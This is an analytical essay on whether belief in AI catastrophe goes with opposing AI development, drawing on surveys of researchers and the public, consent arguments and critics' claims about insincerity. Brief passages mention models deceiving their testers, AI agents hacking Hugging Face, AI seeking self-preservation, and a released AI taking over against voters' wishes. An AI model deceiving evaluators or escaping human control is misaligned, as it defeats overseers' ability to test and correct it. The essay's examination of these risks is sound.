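Nozick thought we may not violate people's rights even to prevent others from committing more violations. Martin Smith notes that Nozick allowed a possible exception for averting "catastrophic moral horror". Human extinction surely qualifies, so even a strong believer in rights could let the careful lab join if there were no better way to reduce the danger.

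### Who has to prove what

In August 2026, Klotz argued in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that people who want to build AGI must show that its risks are manageable, and that opponents don't have to show that the risks are unmanageable. Klotz says this doesn't mean that AGI should be banned.

Klotz's main evidence comes from evolution. Horseshoe crabs have survived for over 450 million years without general intelligence, while our species is about 300,000 years old and has invented several ways to destroy itself. He concludes that even an AI with the right goals might be dangerous. This evidence is thin because it rests on a single intelligent species, and Klotz calls it suggestive rather than conclusive.

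His claim about the burden of proof rests on the precautionary principle, which treaties have included since 1992, and doesn't depend on the point about horseshoe crabs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principle is that governments may, and often should, act against a danger that scientists have reason to suspect but can't yet prove. Nozick argues that people living near a factory who stop its owner from using a very risky process don't owe the owner for lost profits.

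Decker could instead ask opponents to prove that a delay is worth the deaths. But if imposing a risk is worse than failing to remove one, it is fair to ask for more proof from the people who impose it.

Häggström agrees that the burden is on developers and thinks they have "utterly failed" to meet it. No finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter, and a clever enough model may deceive its testers. He compares OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 with a Manhattan Project report on whether the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Both reports concluded that disaster was unlikely and called for more research, and both projects went ahead.

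The effect of a burden of proof depends on how much risk is acceptable and who judges the evidence. Klotz doesn't give a figure for acceptable risk. His position amounts to a ban for now if developers have to show that the risk is below one in a million, which nobody can do at present, but it changes very little if they only have to persuade their own safety teams.

### Whether a vote could make it acceptable

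Decker believes that everyone alive would, if asked, accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. He points out that we take risks every day for lesser pleasures. But we choose most of those risks ourselves, and a surgeon must ask for consent even when the patient would probably say yes.

Philosophers who rely on hypothetical agreement disagree about what people would agree to. John Rawls thought that people who didn't know their place in society would make the worst position as good as possible, while John Harsanyi thought they would choose the highest expected well-being. People choosing Harsanyi's way might take a gamble that more cautious people would refuse, so it would be simpler to ask actual people whether they accept the risk.

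Altman seemed to recognize this objection in 2016, when he talked about letting people elect representatives to a new governance board. He said that if he weren't involved, he would wonder, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* quotes the remark and complains that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has ever asked the public for permission.

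Asking for every individual's consent, as doctors do, would give each person a veto. Häggström thinks that would halt technological progress. He wants collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He would want this even if AI were certain not to kill anyone, because it could still upend everybody's work and way of life.

A vote by a well-informed public to develop general AI could turn an opponent into a supporter without changing their view of the danger. Suppose two people both put the risk of catastrophe at 10%. One opposes development because nobody asked the public, and the other because 10% is too high. After the vote, the first would have no objection left, while the second would think the voters had made a terrible mistake.

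People who believe in strong individual rights may not be satisfied by a vote either, since a majority can't authorize a game of Russian roulette with a minority's lives. But in a vote on AI, the majority would take the same risk as everyone else. That makes it more like a vote to build a nuclear power station, which most people consider legitimate even if some neighbors vote against it.

Deciding who should vote is harder. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so Congress can't consent for everyone. Nearly a third of the people at risk are children. *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working in the AGI industry*, a 2025 forum post, accuses the industry of "recklessly imposing extinction risks on all of our kids". Parents consent to risky treatment for their children, but usually only when a child is ill.

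If the public can vote to authorize building AI, it can also vote to forbid it, and a company that claimed to respect public consent would then have to stop. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) warns that some people in the industry might not comply. In its example, the public votes to keep AI under human control. Utilitarians want as much well-being as possible, whether humans or machines enjoy it, and some might be tempted to release an AI that could take over because they expected it to make better decisions than the voters.

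## How often fear of catastrophe and opposition to AI go together

Believing that AI may be catastrophic doesn't by itself commit anyone to opposing its development, but the two views could still usually go together. Surveys are the only way to find out how often people who fear AI also oppose it.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that fear of catastrophe causes opposition to AI. Fear may cause it, since a higher risk makes building AI less attractive. But people who dislike AI because it threatens their jobs may also find extinction easier to believe in, and people who build AI may find it harder to believe in, as Yoshua Bengio says he did. People may also pick up both views from the same friends and colleagues.

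The best evidence would be a large survey that asked the same people how dangerous AI is and whether anyone should build it, then reported how their two answers were related. Most surveys ask only one of these questions or report the answers separately.

### Worry and speed among AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. It was the largest survey of its kind at the time, but it predates the rapid progress and alarms of 2026.

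In a survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. The share was 38% for "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction, and 47% for AI causing extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. It was 41% when the question covered only the next 100 years, and 51% when it named people's inability to control AI as the cause.

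The 51% is odd, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each version, and naming a cause may have made the danger easier to imagine. A few percentage points in surveys like this one may therefore be due to the wording.

Respondents to the survey also chose the speed of AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 5% chose much slower, 30% somewhat slower, 27% the current speed, 23% somewhat faster and 16% much faster. In total, 34.7% preferred slower progress and 38.4% preferred faster.

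These totals limit how much worry and a wish for slower progress can overlap. Researchers count as worried here if they gave at least a 10% chance of an extinction-level outcome. If 51.4% were worried and 34.7% wanted slower progress, then at least 16.7% were worried but did not want slower progress. The table gives the smallest and largest possible size of several groups, as a share of all the researchers.

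| Group | If 38% were worried | If 51% were worried |
|---|---|---|
| Worried, preferred slower progress | 0–35% | 0–35% |
| Worried, preferred faster progress | 0–38% | 0–38% |
| Worried, did not prefer slower progress | 3–38% | 17–51% |
| Worried, did not prefer *much* slower progress | 33–38% | 47–51% |

The first two rows don't show whether everyone who wanted slower progress was worried or none of them were. The last row is much more informative, because so few people chose "much slower" that at least about nine in ten of the worried researchers must have chosen something else.

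This has several problems as a measure of opposition to AI. Only 675 people answered the question about speed, and they were not the same group that answered any one version of the extinction question. With samples of this size, the true figure could be zero for the 3% in the table, but not for the 17%.

People answering the question also had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the worry that rivals would race ahead. A researcher who builds AI only because others will could honestly answer "slower" and still keep building it. Someone else could answer "slower" but oppose any law to slow AI down, because the question was about optimism, not policy.

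The five-year period also matters, because the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Someone who feared those machines might have seen no point in slowing down the much weaker AI of 2023. Dario Amodei, for example, says he saw no point in doing so.

It should be easy to count how many of the worried respondents also wanted AI to slow down. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a summary by the organization that ran the survey, reports the answers on risk and speed separately but links to the full set of anonymized responses. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, about 95% of respondents answered some version of the extinction question, so nearly all of the 675 who answered the question on speed must have answered both.

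Grace and her colleagues found that about 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. So about a third of all the researchers expected AI to turn out well but took the risk of extinction seriously. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good outcome. This fits the earlier suggestion that estimates of danger and benefit tend to rise together.

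About 70% of researchers wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, twice as many as wanted slower progress in AI. If the samples are comparable, at least a third wanted more safety research but not slower progress. After reading a short argument that advanced AI may pursue the wrong goals, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but only 31% thought it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

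Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that seems at first to contradict these findings. The survey asked over 4,000 AI researchers "What worries you most about AI?", and 3,718 answered in their own words. Only about 3% of them named existential risk and another 4% the problem of aligning and controlling AI, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation.

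Karanam concludes that extinction isn't most researchers' main worry. That may be true even though half of them give extinction a 10% chance, since a person can believe that and still worry more about fraud happening now. It may also help explain why so few wanted much slower progress, because a danger that people mention only when asked probably has little effect on what they want done. In the same survey, 1.6% were most worried by how fast AI was moving and 1.0% by the possibility that progress would stall.

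### Tools or agents

Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their views of the danger went together with their preferred date for AGI. This link was one of the strongest in the survey.

Field describes two clusters of belief. Experts in one see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that AI will have no goals of its own, that people can switch it off if it misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. They also tend to want AGI soon. Experts in the other cluster see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent. They expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself, and they put more weight on safety and caution.

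On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), people who wanted AGI soon gave an average of 3.4 to the statement that we can always just turn off badly behaved AIs. People who never wanted AGI built gave it an average of 1.8.

Preferences also varied by occupation. Most safety researchers wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon", so even the most worried group mostly objected to its timing rather than to AGI itself. People in industry were more divided. Field writes that "36" of them preferred rapid development, which must mean 36%, or roughly six people, because at most about 18 respondents worked in industry.

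The survey included even fewer safety researchers, about ten at most. Most came from a single fellowship program in Cambridge, which also supported the survey. People who spend a summer together discussing AI risk may come to share views on both danger and timing without having reasoned from one to the other. Only about 10% of the people Field invited took part, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply.

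Field also measures belief in risk loosely, by asking whether respondents agree with general statements instead of asking them for probabilities. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Both statements can be true, since a risk can be real and still be exaggerated, but it is hard to say whether people who agreed with both should count as worried.

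Field suggests that many experts dismiss the danger because they don't know the research on it. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than people), 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of those who didn't know it. But fear of AI may instead lead people to the research, because those who already fear it have more reason to read about how to control it. In the survey, reading a short passage about the dangers changed people's opinions only slightly.

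### People who are already very worried

If fear of catastrophe reliably led people to oppose AI, the pattern should be easiest to see among those who think catastrophe is quite likely. In February 2026, leaders and thinkers in AI safety answered a survey before a summit on existential risk, and 59 of them let the organizers publish their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause, was 25%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

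The survey covered where respondents thought people working on existential risk should put more effort, but not whether they wanted AI slowed down or stopped. The clearest preference, shared by 43 of the 59, was for more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards less work on the danger of AI itself taking over, though those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more.

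One respondent said they would make a slowdown, pause or moratorium a category of its own and give it much more effort, because every plan for going at full speed looked so fragile. Others may have agreed, since advocacy and policy were among the most popular areas for extra money, while only 15% chose technical safety research. But advocacy can mean campaigning for a ban or for independent audits, so it's unclear from these answers how many wanted to stop AI.

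Asking them directly might not have settled much either, because the result would have depended on who was invited. Critics complained that the organizers had mainly invited one circle of people with similar ideas. One critic listed five other groups that worry about existential risk, including campaigners for a pause and a group close to Anthropic that is more favorable to racing. An attendee replied that about half of these groups were decently represented. Inviting more pause campaigners, or more people from the group close to Anthropic, would have changed how often fear and opposition appeared to go together.

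Following people as their fears change would avoid some of this difficulty. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey that did this at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. The speaker was Nate Soares, who with Eliezer Yudkowsky wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Before and after the talk, 89 audience members estimated the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded.

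The median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%. A third of the audience raised their estimates and 7% lowered them. People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates the most, while none of the ten self-described experts became more worried. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although their answers were anonymous.

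Kestin and Soares also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, using the words of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. Agreement rose from 93% beforehand to 96% afterwards. But the heads of the leading AI companies signed that statement, so agreeing with it doesn't indicate opposition to AI. The survey didn't ask about a ban, so it doesn't show whether the people who became more worried also became more opposed.

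### Opposition without fear in the general public

Among the researchers surveyed in 2023, worry was more common than a wish for slower progress. The reverse may be true of the general public. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites polls from 2023 in which 43% of people were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, while about 60% supported the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed.

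If both figures describe the same public, at least 17% of people supported the pause without being even somewhat concerned about extinction. They may have been thinking of jobs, fake news or the power of technology companies. The share could be much larger, because some people who were concerned about extinction may have opposed the pause.

These figures come from separate polls, so the comparison is rough. People also readily agree with statements that sound worried. Kestin and Soares mention a July 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, far more than the 43% who said they were concerned about that risk. Some people probably think governments should guard against extinction just in case, as they might with asteroids, without being worried themselves.

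### More perceived risk, more support for military AI

Sometimes people who see more danger in AI are more willing to use it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) analyzes a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries: the United States, China, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland.

Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from analyzing satellite images to a defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Respondents also rated, among other things, AI's benefits and risks for society and their own attitudes to military force.

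Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people who saw more risk in AI would support military AI less, but they found the opposite. Each extra point on the risk scale went with 0.10 points more support, after accounting for the other answers and for age, gender, education and country. This is a small effect, amounting to a difference of about 0.6 points between the bottom and top of the risk scale. Each extra point of perceived benefit went with 0.45 points more support, over four times as much. The link with risk also held for the defense system that kills without human intervention, even though this was the least popular use in every country.

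Jungherr and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may think AI is dangerous because it is powerful, and if they expect other countries to build military AI, they may conclude that their own country needs it too. This resembles the reasoning of AI companies that build AI because others will. Alternatively, the risk questions may partly measure how important people think AI is. Somebody who expects AI to change everything may rate it as both very dangerous and very useful.

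The survey can't show which explanation is right, because people answered it only once. Another possibility is that some people give high ratings to whatever they are asked about. That would also help explain why people with more confidence in the international order were more supportive of military AI, when the researchers had expected them to be less supportive.

The study is weaker evidence about fear of extinction than about perceived risk in general, because only one of its four risk questions was about threats to humanity's existence. The others were about unemployment, the manipulation of voters and losing control over our lives. Participants also didn't say whether they wanted general AI. A person could support using AI to read satellite photographs and still want a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

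### What podcast guests disagree about

Surveys rarely record how people reached their beliefs. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied people's reasoning by analyzing what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show, said about AI between 2018 and March 2026.

Two language models independently broke each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, and a third compared their versions with the original and produced a final one. The models sorted the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and value judgments. They also added premises that the guest seemed to rely on but didn't state. Two people checked 200 of the resulting arguments, and neither had reservations about 196 of them.

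The researchers then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones. The conclusions contradicted each other in 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs, and the researchers used the models to look for the basic disagreements from which the others followed. Of these basic disagreements, 40% were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts, and only 11% about values.

Yann LeCun thinks the dangers of AI are manageable, while Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

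Koçak and colleagues classified guests by whether they were optimistic or pessimistic about the risk, not by whether they wanted AI built, so their results don't show that values matter little in the argument over whether to build it. Two people can disagree about how likely extinction is without disagreeing about values. LeCun puts the risk near zero and Yampolskiy puts it near 100%, so their estimates alone could explain opposite views on development. If two people both put it at 20% and still disagreed about development, something other than their estimates would have to explain why.

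The study's comparison of Sam Altman with the investor Ray Dalio is closer to an argument about what to do. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs. Two of their four basic disagreements are about causes, such as whether displaced workers will find new jobs without government help. The other two are about values: whether the change is desirable if it damages social stability, and whether it calls for urgent action even if people benefit on average. But this is only one pair, and disagreements about values were only 7% of all basic disagreements about employment.

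Guests also left value premises unsaid more often than any other kind. The models classified 42.5% of value premises as implicit, compared with 9% of claims about current facts. That fits the idea that people often move from a belief about risk to a view about development without stating the premise that connects them. But the models identified unstated premises by assuming that each speaker's argument made sense and adding whatever it needed, so they could have credited guests with principles the guests had never considered and might reject.

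## How critics run the two positions together

The language models in the podcast study had to guess which premises a speaker had left out. People who argue about AI do the same, usually with less care. They learn that someone fears catastrophe, or that someone builds AI, and supply the other half of that person's view themselves. Four versions are common:

1. Anyone who fears catastrophe must want AI stopped, so people who fear it and still build it are liars or hypocrites.
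2. Anyone who warns of catastrophe is an enemy of technology, or wants regulation that protects big companies from competition.
3. Anyone who supports building AI must think it is safe.
4. People who fear AI and people who promote it are really one camp.

### "Watch their actions, not their words"

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay on the website of his investment firm a16z, Andreessen (2023) noted that some people who warned that AI could kill everyone were also building or funding it. He thought they were boasting about the importance of their work by calling it deadly, and he told readers to "watch their actions, not their words".

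Andreessen compared them to Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientists who built the first atomic bomb. When Oppenheimer agonized about it, the mathematician John von Neumann reportedly said that some people "confess guilt to claim credit for the sin". The comparison doesn't help Andreessen much, because even if Oppenheimer was vain, the bomb was as dangerous as he thought.

In September 2026, the Daily Wire, a conservative news site, made a stronger accusation, calling Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic "an op" that served the company's interests. On this theory, fear of AI makes Anthropic's product look powerful and leads to rules that could eliminate its competitors.

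Conduct may be only weak evidence of what people believe. Suppose 1,000 people have publicly warned that AI may cause catastrophe, and half of them mean it. Suppose also that 10% of the sincere people build AI, compared with 20% of the insincere ones, who have less reason to hold back. Then 50 sincere and 100 insincere people build AI, so a builder who warns of catastrophe has a 33% chance of being sincere, down from 50% for the whole group.

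In general, if s is the share who are sincere, and a and b are the shares of sincere and insincere people who build, the chance that a builder is sincere is

s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × b).

Nobody has measured any of these numbers, and the answer is very sensitive to them.

| Share who are sincere (s) | Sincere people who build (a) | Insincere people who build (b) | Chance that a builder is sincere |
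|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| 80% | 10% | 20% | 67% |
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 1% | 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 60% |

A critic who is sure that worried people would almost never build AI will choose a very low value for *a*. But many worried people build it because they expect others to do so anyway, which raises *a*. Fear may even draw people into the industry. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Truthdig, 2023), the philosopher Émile Torres argues that OpenAI and DeepMind exist partly because of people who worried about humanity's long-term future. Torres is a harsh critic of these people and has no reason to flatter them. If fear makes people more likely to build AI, building it is evidence that they are sincere.

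The starting figure, s, matters just as much. Someone who finds the idea of AI killing everyone absurd will struggle to believe that anyone else takes it seriously. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) observe in *Views on AI aren't binary* that people's estimates of the risk influence whether they think those who warn of it are acting in good faith. A critic argues in a circle if they start from disbelief in the risk, conclude that the warnings are insincere, and then use that insincerity as a reason to disbelieve in the risk.

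Proving that a speaker is lying wouldn't show that AI is safe either. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that the danger is serious. Suppose also that an honest expert would warn of it 80% of the time if it were serious and 20% of the time if it weren't. Hearing the warning should raise your estimate to 63%. If you then discover that the speaker would have given the same warning whatever the facts, because the warning sells software, your estimate should return to 30%.

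A lower figure is justified only if you learn that the speaker has studied the question and privately thinks the danger is imaginary. On the same numbers, it would be about 10%. But in his resignation post, which The Daily Wire quotes, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in public to sound sensible while expressing fear in private. He is only one witness, though he had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

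Andreessen accepts that it isn't enough to "impugn their motives", and he argues separately that AI won't kill us because it isn't alive, so it has no goals, and it will no more come to life than a toaster will. This argument at least addresses the risk, but it isn't a good one, since the AI agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 weren't alive either.

### Warnings that pay and warnings that cost

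Bristow and colleagues list several ways AI companies can benefit from talk of extinction, whether or not the risk is real. Such talk makes the technology sound powerful, which helps with publicity, recruitment and investment. It lets executives dominate discussions about regulation, and may lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow. It also draws attention away from copyright, surveillance and low pay. News organizations benefit too, because frightening stories attract readers.

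Bristow and colleagues conclude that well-meaning academics and campaigners can unintentionally promote these companies' interests. Critics who show only that a warning is useful to Anthropic therefore haven't shown that it is insincere or false.

It is also not obvious that frightening people about AI helps to sell it. The heads of Meta, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia have as much reason as Dario Amodei to advertise powerful AI, yet most of them have played down the risk. The Daily Wire itself asks why a company would undermine public confidence just before a huge stock market flotation.

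The public was also unreceptive to this kind of advertising. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, cites a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64% of people said building data centers rapidly wasn't a good thing. Within about two days of Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. Such warnings would have been a big risk for a company that only wanted rules to hold back its rivals.

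Companies still have financial reasons to slant what they say. The Israeli newspaper Globes reports in *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* that Anthropic kept preparing a flotation that could raise up to $100 billion, even as Amodei called for a slowdown. OpenAI postponed its own flotation, which could have raised at least $60 billion, and Sam Altman gave safety concerns as the main reason. Globes acknowledges that OpenAI may have been planning the delay anyway, but if it wasn't, the warnings cost the company a lot of money.

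Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon's warning cost him his shares in Anthropic. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* notes that other researchers who quit over safety had typically waited for their shares to vest. Coxon quit two months before his would have vested, which suggests that he was not acting cynically.

Suppose 5% of sincere builders would give up their shares like this, compared with 0.5% of insincere ones. Doing so would raise the chance that a builder is sincere from 33% to 83%, so a single costly act can outweigh the evidence of having built AI.

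What the speaker gives up must be weighed against what he might gain. Coxon became famous, and he still holds shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. But he accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI, which would be unlikely to raise the price of its shares.

The Daily Wire also finds it suspicious that leaders of three campaign groups shared the post within 15 minutes, and that Jaan Tallinn, a major investor in Anthropic, had funded each group or its sister organization. Coxon told Fox News that he hadn't coordinated with anyone. Even if he had, that would be little evidence that he was insincere, because sincere whistleblowers want attention as much as fake ones do. If 80% of sincere whistleblowers and 90% of fake ones would line up allies and a newspaper beforehand, learning that someone had done so would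 lower the chance that they were sincere only from 50% to 47%.

The size of Coxon's audience is even weaker evidence. The Daily Wire argues that powerful people must have wanted the post to spread. Lichtenberg points out that people with more standing had already given similar warnings to much smaller audiences. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million, while Coxon's post drew more than 100 million.

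Lichtenberg's explanation is that public opinion turned against data centers in between, and that Coxon's post may then have set off an availability cascade. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use this term for the process by which a belief comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so we can't judge from the number of views whether Coxon was right.

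Employees who stay don't make the same sacrifice, but what they say can still be awkward for their employer. Evan Hubinger admitted that Anthropic, where he works, had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Anthropic also markets itself on safety, so someone who only wanted to advertise its power would probably not have admitted this.

Andreessen also says that AI safety experts are "paid to be doomers". Some do depend on grants from people who fear AI, which could bias them. But Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, so the same reasoning would count against his optimism.

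### Enemies of technology and friends of regulation

Andreessen's October 2023 manifesto goes beyond accusing people of posturing. 404 Media quotes a passage about a 60-year campaign "against technology and against life". He lists "existential risk" among its names, along with "sustainability", "tech ethics" and the "Precautionary Principle". He says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but Fortune (2023) quotes him as writing that if people block AI that could have prevented deaths, those deaths are "a form of murder".

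Andreessen's charge that slowing AI is a form of murder assumes that AI won't kill anyone. If there is a real chance that it will kill everybody, the same reasoning would make hurrying a form of murder too. His accusation relies on his own low estimate of the risk, which the people he accuses don't share.

Many people who want AI stopped do not oppose technology in general. The Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute both want humanity to benefit from advanced AI eventually. Brennan notes in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that Eliezer Yudkowsky shares Andreessen's belief that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars.

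Torres, one of the fiercest critics of Yudkowsky and his allies, fits Andreessen's description of an enemy of technology better than they do, and may be the best example of one. Brennan quotes Torres as calling for humanity "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation", but allows that Torres may have put this more strongly than they meant.

David Sacks instead accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to its own advantage. On October 14, 2025, when he was the White House's AI adviser, he wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025) reports that Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups. Fortune (2026) reports that he repeated the charge in August 2026, after another investor claimed to have heard that Amodei thought Anthropic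 might one day be the world's only private company.

Andreessen explains how capture could happen even if most people who warn about AI are sincere. He borrows economists' theory about the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s, which "Baptists" supported because they thought alcohol was ruining society and "bootleggers" supported because they made fortunes selling it illegally. For AI, he says the Baptists are people who truly believe it may kill everyone, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that keep out new competitors. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. After the 2008 financial crisis, he says, Congress passed a law to deal with banks that were too big to fail, and the same banks are now much bigger.

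This is a reasonable worry about some kinds of regulation. If every AI developer needed a license that cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the license, while a startup with $40 million in revenue would spend half. If the large company lobbied for the rule, Sacks would be right to be suspicious.

Critics who call a warning of extinction from AI a bid for regulatory capture have to say which rule the speaker wants and who would gain from it, because the warning alone isn't enough evidence. People who want a limit on the largest training runs, or a treaty banning work on superintelligence, may be wrong, but they are hardly protecting the incumbents. The limit would affect the biggest companies first, and the treaty would end much of Anthropic's business.

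The two accusations are also hard to reconcile, because an enemy of technology wants less AI, while a company that captures its regulator wants to sell more of it. Critics can direct both at the same movement only by treating people with different aims as one group. Fortune (2025) describes a similar reply to Sacks's talk of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Some groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, want heavy regulation or a pause. Others, such as the foundation Open Philanthropy, fund safety research at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic.

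### A pause as the test of fear

People also make the opposite inference, that those who support AI believe it is safe. In *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, a KQED podcast episode from late 2025, the presenter described "boosters" as people who are "optimistic that AI will pave the way to our utopian future" and "doomers" as people who expect AI to bring collapse and extinction.

These definitions fit neither Amodei, who puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 25% and builds AI, nor I. J. Good, who thought the ultraintelligent machine might escape control and wanted it built soon. They also imply that people must choose between believing in the danger and believing in the benefits. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted both when he wrote, around March 2026, that doomers are right about AI's risk and accelerationists are right about its promise. Accepting both still leaves open the question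 of whether to build it.

Worried people would make the same mistake if they treated support for a pause as the test of whether someone takes the risk seriously. Coxon came close to this in the thread announcing his resignation, which is reproduced in Yeniçağ's Turkish news report *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. He took up the common question of why people build AI if they really believe it could kill everyone, and answered that many people at OpenAI haven't deeply absorbed the risks. He also asked researchers at AI companies whether they should keep their heads down because it is all happening anyway, or demand different conditions.

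Coxon may be right about OpenAI, where he had spent most of the previous three years. He didn't make the same claim about Anthropic, so he didn't infer that everyone who builds AI must be blind to the danger.

Support for a slowdown is a poor test of whether someone is worried about AI, because many worried people don't support one. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, at least a third of those worried about extinction, on the widest measure of worry, did not prefer slower progress. A test that required support for a pause would also miss Amodei.

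The test would also pass some people it shouldn't. A voter might support a pause because they are worried about electricity bills, and Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause but started an AI company four months later. It is simpler to ask people how likely they think catastrophe is.

### Whether doomers and boosters are one camp

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna reject both sides of the argument about extinction. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, they call the language of p(doom) "a ruse to keep us focused on imaginary scenarios" while companies take people's work and data and harm them in ordinary ways. One of their examples is Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his young daughters because facial recognition software had matched his driver's license photograph to a video of someone else stealing.

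In the KQED interview, Bender described doomers and boosters as holding "the same position with just a different twist at the end". In her account, both think AI is real, imminent and inevitable, but doomers think it will kill us all and boosters think it will solve all our problems.

Bender is right that both groups expect AI to become enormously powerful before long. If they are wrong, banning superintelligence is as pointless as racing to build it, and a critic can answer both groups with the same evidence. But Bender and Hanna finished their book in late 2024, and this expectation has become much harder to dismiss now that AI does a large and growing share of the work of building its successors.

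The two groups disagree about whether powerful AI is inevitable. Amodei says it is, and so do many others who build it. But people who campaign for a worldwide ban have to think that a ban could work. The "If" in the title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leaves open the possibility that no one will build it.

The "twist at the end" also matters a great deal. Two doctors may agree that a drug is powerful, but if one thinks it will cure the patient and the other thinks it will kill him, only the first will prescribe it. The table shows how the groupings change depending on the question asked.

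| Who | Will AI soon be enormously powerful? | Might it kill everyone? | Should people build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Yes | Almost certainly, with present methods | No, not for now |
| Dario Amodei | Yes | Yes | Yes, but more slowly |
| Marc Andreessen | Yes | No | Yes, without slowing down |
| Emily Bender and Alex Hanna | No | No | No |

Yudkowsky agrees with Andreessen about the power of AI, but he is much closer to Bender and Hanna on whether to build general AI. Hanna argued in the same interview that doomers and boosters are often the same people or move in the same circles, and that many people who work on alignment are employed in the industry and don't oppose building AI. That is true of the safety researchers at Anthropic, but not of those who left in protest or who want the company closed.

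Sanders also doesn't fit neatly into the idea of a single camp. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, a May 2026 episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2026) mocked his "descent into doomerism" after he hosted a panel on AI's threat to human existence. His fear of extinction led him towards a bill that would pause AI development. Critics of AI companies might have welcomed the bill even if they thought he supported it for a bad reason.

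### Gebru and Torres on the worldview behind AI

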